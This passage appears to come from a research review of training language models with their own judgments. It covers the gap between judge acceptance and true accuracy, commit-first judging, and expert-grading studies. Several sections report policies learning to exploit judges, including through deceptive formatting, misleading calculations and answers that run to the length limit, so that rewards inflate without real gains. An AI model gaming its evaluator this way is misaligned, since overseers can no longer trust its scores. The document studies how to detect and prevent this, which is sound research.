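Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and $f$ its false-positive rate. The share of all answers it accepts is

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \le 1 - a$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. The gap is largest when the judge accepts every answer, in which case it equals the share of wrong answers. Before self-play, Qwen3-4B had $a = 0.209$, $t = 0.964$ and $f = 0.651$, so the gap was 0.515 − 0.008, or 0.51.

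The table compares the gaps after self-play with the maximum implied by the accuracy before it.

| Setting | Accuracy before | Maximum gap | Gap after | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, full reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54.0% |
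| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | – |

The bound holds for any judge that accepts or rejects answers, because the acceptance rate cannot exceed 100%. Zhou calls it falsifiable, but it could fail in the table only if accuracy fell during training. The bound shows how much inflation is possible but gives no evidence about its cause.

With full reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but the gap was small because there were few of them. A developer who looked only at the gap would underestimate the judge's errors, which would matter more on harder questions.

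Large gaps can also appear when the model reasons in full. In a coding experiment without training, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs per problem with full reasoning, then acted as the judge and chose among them. The gap between acceptance by the judge and success on hidden tests grew from 0.20 for a single program to 0.59 for the best of 16, while the success rate of the chosen programs rose only from 27% to 29%. Low accuracy is therefore a more likely condition for large inflation than suppressed reasoning. The evidence still comes from small models, with policies of at most 14 billion parameters.

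### Solving the problem before comparing

Zhou tried two ways of making the judge rely less on the answer it was grading. Telling the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if uncertain lowered the false-positive rate only from 0.89, under the ordinary prompt, to 0.719. The second method, commit-first judging, required the judge to write "My answer:" and its own solution before any comparison, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 0.012, or about one wrong answer accepted in the 128-question sample, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

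This can work so well because the matching rule requires a judge that has written x = 8 to reject x = 6.5. The judge would accept 6.5 only if it had made the same mistake. If its own solution doesn't depend on the answer it is grading, its false-positive rate cannot exceed its error rate as a solver, which was 7% for Qwen3-4B. An instruction to recompute doesn't guarantee this limit, because the judge can copy "2x − 3 = 10" into its own working, much as GPT-4 repeated the wrong total for the bookshop bill.

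Zhou concludes that seeing an answer before committing to one anchors the judge to it. The judge may also have had too little opportunity to reason before scoring. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, and its instructions listed the score before the explanation. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer had 2,048 tokens and could reason first. Zhou gives no separate limits for the recompute and commit-first prompts. Qwen3-4B solved only 20% to 30% of the problems when it was the policy and its reasoning was suppressed. If the judge solved no more than that, it could have a false-positive rate of 0.719 without being anchored. Giving every prompt the same number of tokens would separate the two explanations.

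The remedy's success doesn't show what misled the ordinary judge either, because comparing only final answers excludes both plausible derivations and claims of verification.

In the strictest version used as a training reward, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This prevented score inflation, but the policy's accuracy at maths stayed roughly flat.

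### A judge's own mistakes

Committing first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. In the coding experiment, it reduced the gap for an 8B judge from 0.378 to 0.227 but increased it for the 1.7B judge from 0.588 to 0.637.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same pattern with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. A search repeatedly generated programs and kept those that scored best on visible tests and with the judge. In two runs on an interval-merging task, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed hidden tests. The judge had identified the faulty line and cited it as a reason for full marks, which is good evidence that content alone can mislead a judge. Commit-first judging reduced both counts to zero. On a duration-parsing task, it raised the counts from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75, because the judge's own program was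 wrong. The study covers only four small tasks, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

Expert grades show how strongly a judge's accuracy depends on its own ability. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 1,200 answers to finance, maths and reasoning questions. Language-model judges then chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

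| Reference shown to GPT-4o | Questions it could answer | Questions it could not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The questions GPT-4o could not answer may be harder to judge, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop in agreement, because an expert's answer restored most of it. GPT-4o's own answer helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, as in Gozel's experiment. Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than those written by others, which makes self-play particularly risky.

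A persuasive explanation can lead a judge to accept a wrong answer even when the judge can answer the question correctly. In a further test by Cai and colleagues, judges answered 93% of a set of easy questions correctly, yet persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. On the main questions, telling judges to answer before judging raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by only 13% in relative terms.

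### When self-judging worked

Training a model on its own verdicts does not always inflate those verdicts. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is 7 × 3 − 2. A fixed copy of the model judged whether each solution was correct.

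Under the most explicit of four judge prompts, the policy improved by about 20%, as much as when a program checked the solutions. Under the other three, it learned to exploit the judge, and its reward no longer reflected its true performance. Simonds and colleagues attribute the exploitation of small judges to "deceptive formatting and misleading calculations", so both surface cues and plausible content may have contributed.

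Countdown is easier to judge than GSM8K because the solution is a single expression that the judge only has to evaluate. The judge also saw only the text inside the answer tags, which excluded most of the explanation. On integration problems, which are harder to check, the judge accepted about 10% of incorrect solutions and this rate gradually rose, but the policy still improved. An imperfect judge can therefore provide a useful reward if it continues to favour correct answers.

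Arunkumar and colleagues also trained one policy with a grading system that included a language model. The policy's final score was 0.865, close to the 0.871 average with exact rewards. The language model only identified which features an explanation cited, and a program did the scoring, so the model had little opportunity to reward an explanation for sounding right.

### What acceptance rates reveal about the rise

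In Zhou's experiments, an answer whose score rose from 0.45 to 0.55 counted the same as one whose score rose from 0.10 to 0.95. The rise in acceptance from 72% to 94% could therefore come from many small gains near the cut-off or from a new group of answers with very high scores. A histogram of the judge's scores before the cut-off was applied could distinguish these two cases, but the paper reports only acceptance rates.

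An accept-or-reject reward can also stop changing. When Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded only the correct decision, nearly every answer soon earned full marks, and 137 of 150 training steps provided no signal. The explanations continued to change, but the reward could not reflect those changes.

Self-play may have changed some individual answers greatly, judging by the verdicts of the panel of three judges. After self-play, the panel unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, of which 255 were new, and 117 of those replaced answers that none of the three judges had accepted. But the panel had accepted about 457 wrong answers before self-play, so at least 130 of those must have dropped out. With so much movement in both directions, some answers would go from no acceptances to three by chance. The number that went from three to none would provide a baseline, but Zhou does not report it.

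The Gemma runs hint more strongly that a distinct kind of answer spread. In the three runs with inflation, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points, and the share of answers that reached the length limit rose from 14% to 40–44%. In the other two runs, acceptance did not rise, and at most 23% of answers reached the limit. The increase in very long answers is large enough to account for the whole rise in acceptance. Comparing the judge's original scores for the long and short answers would show whether they formed separate groups.
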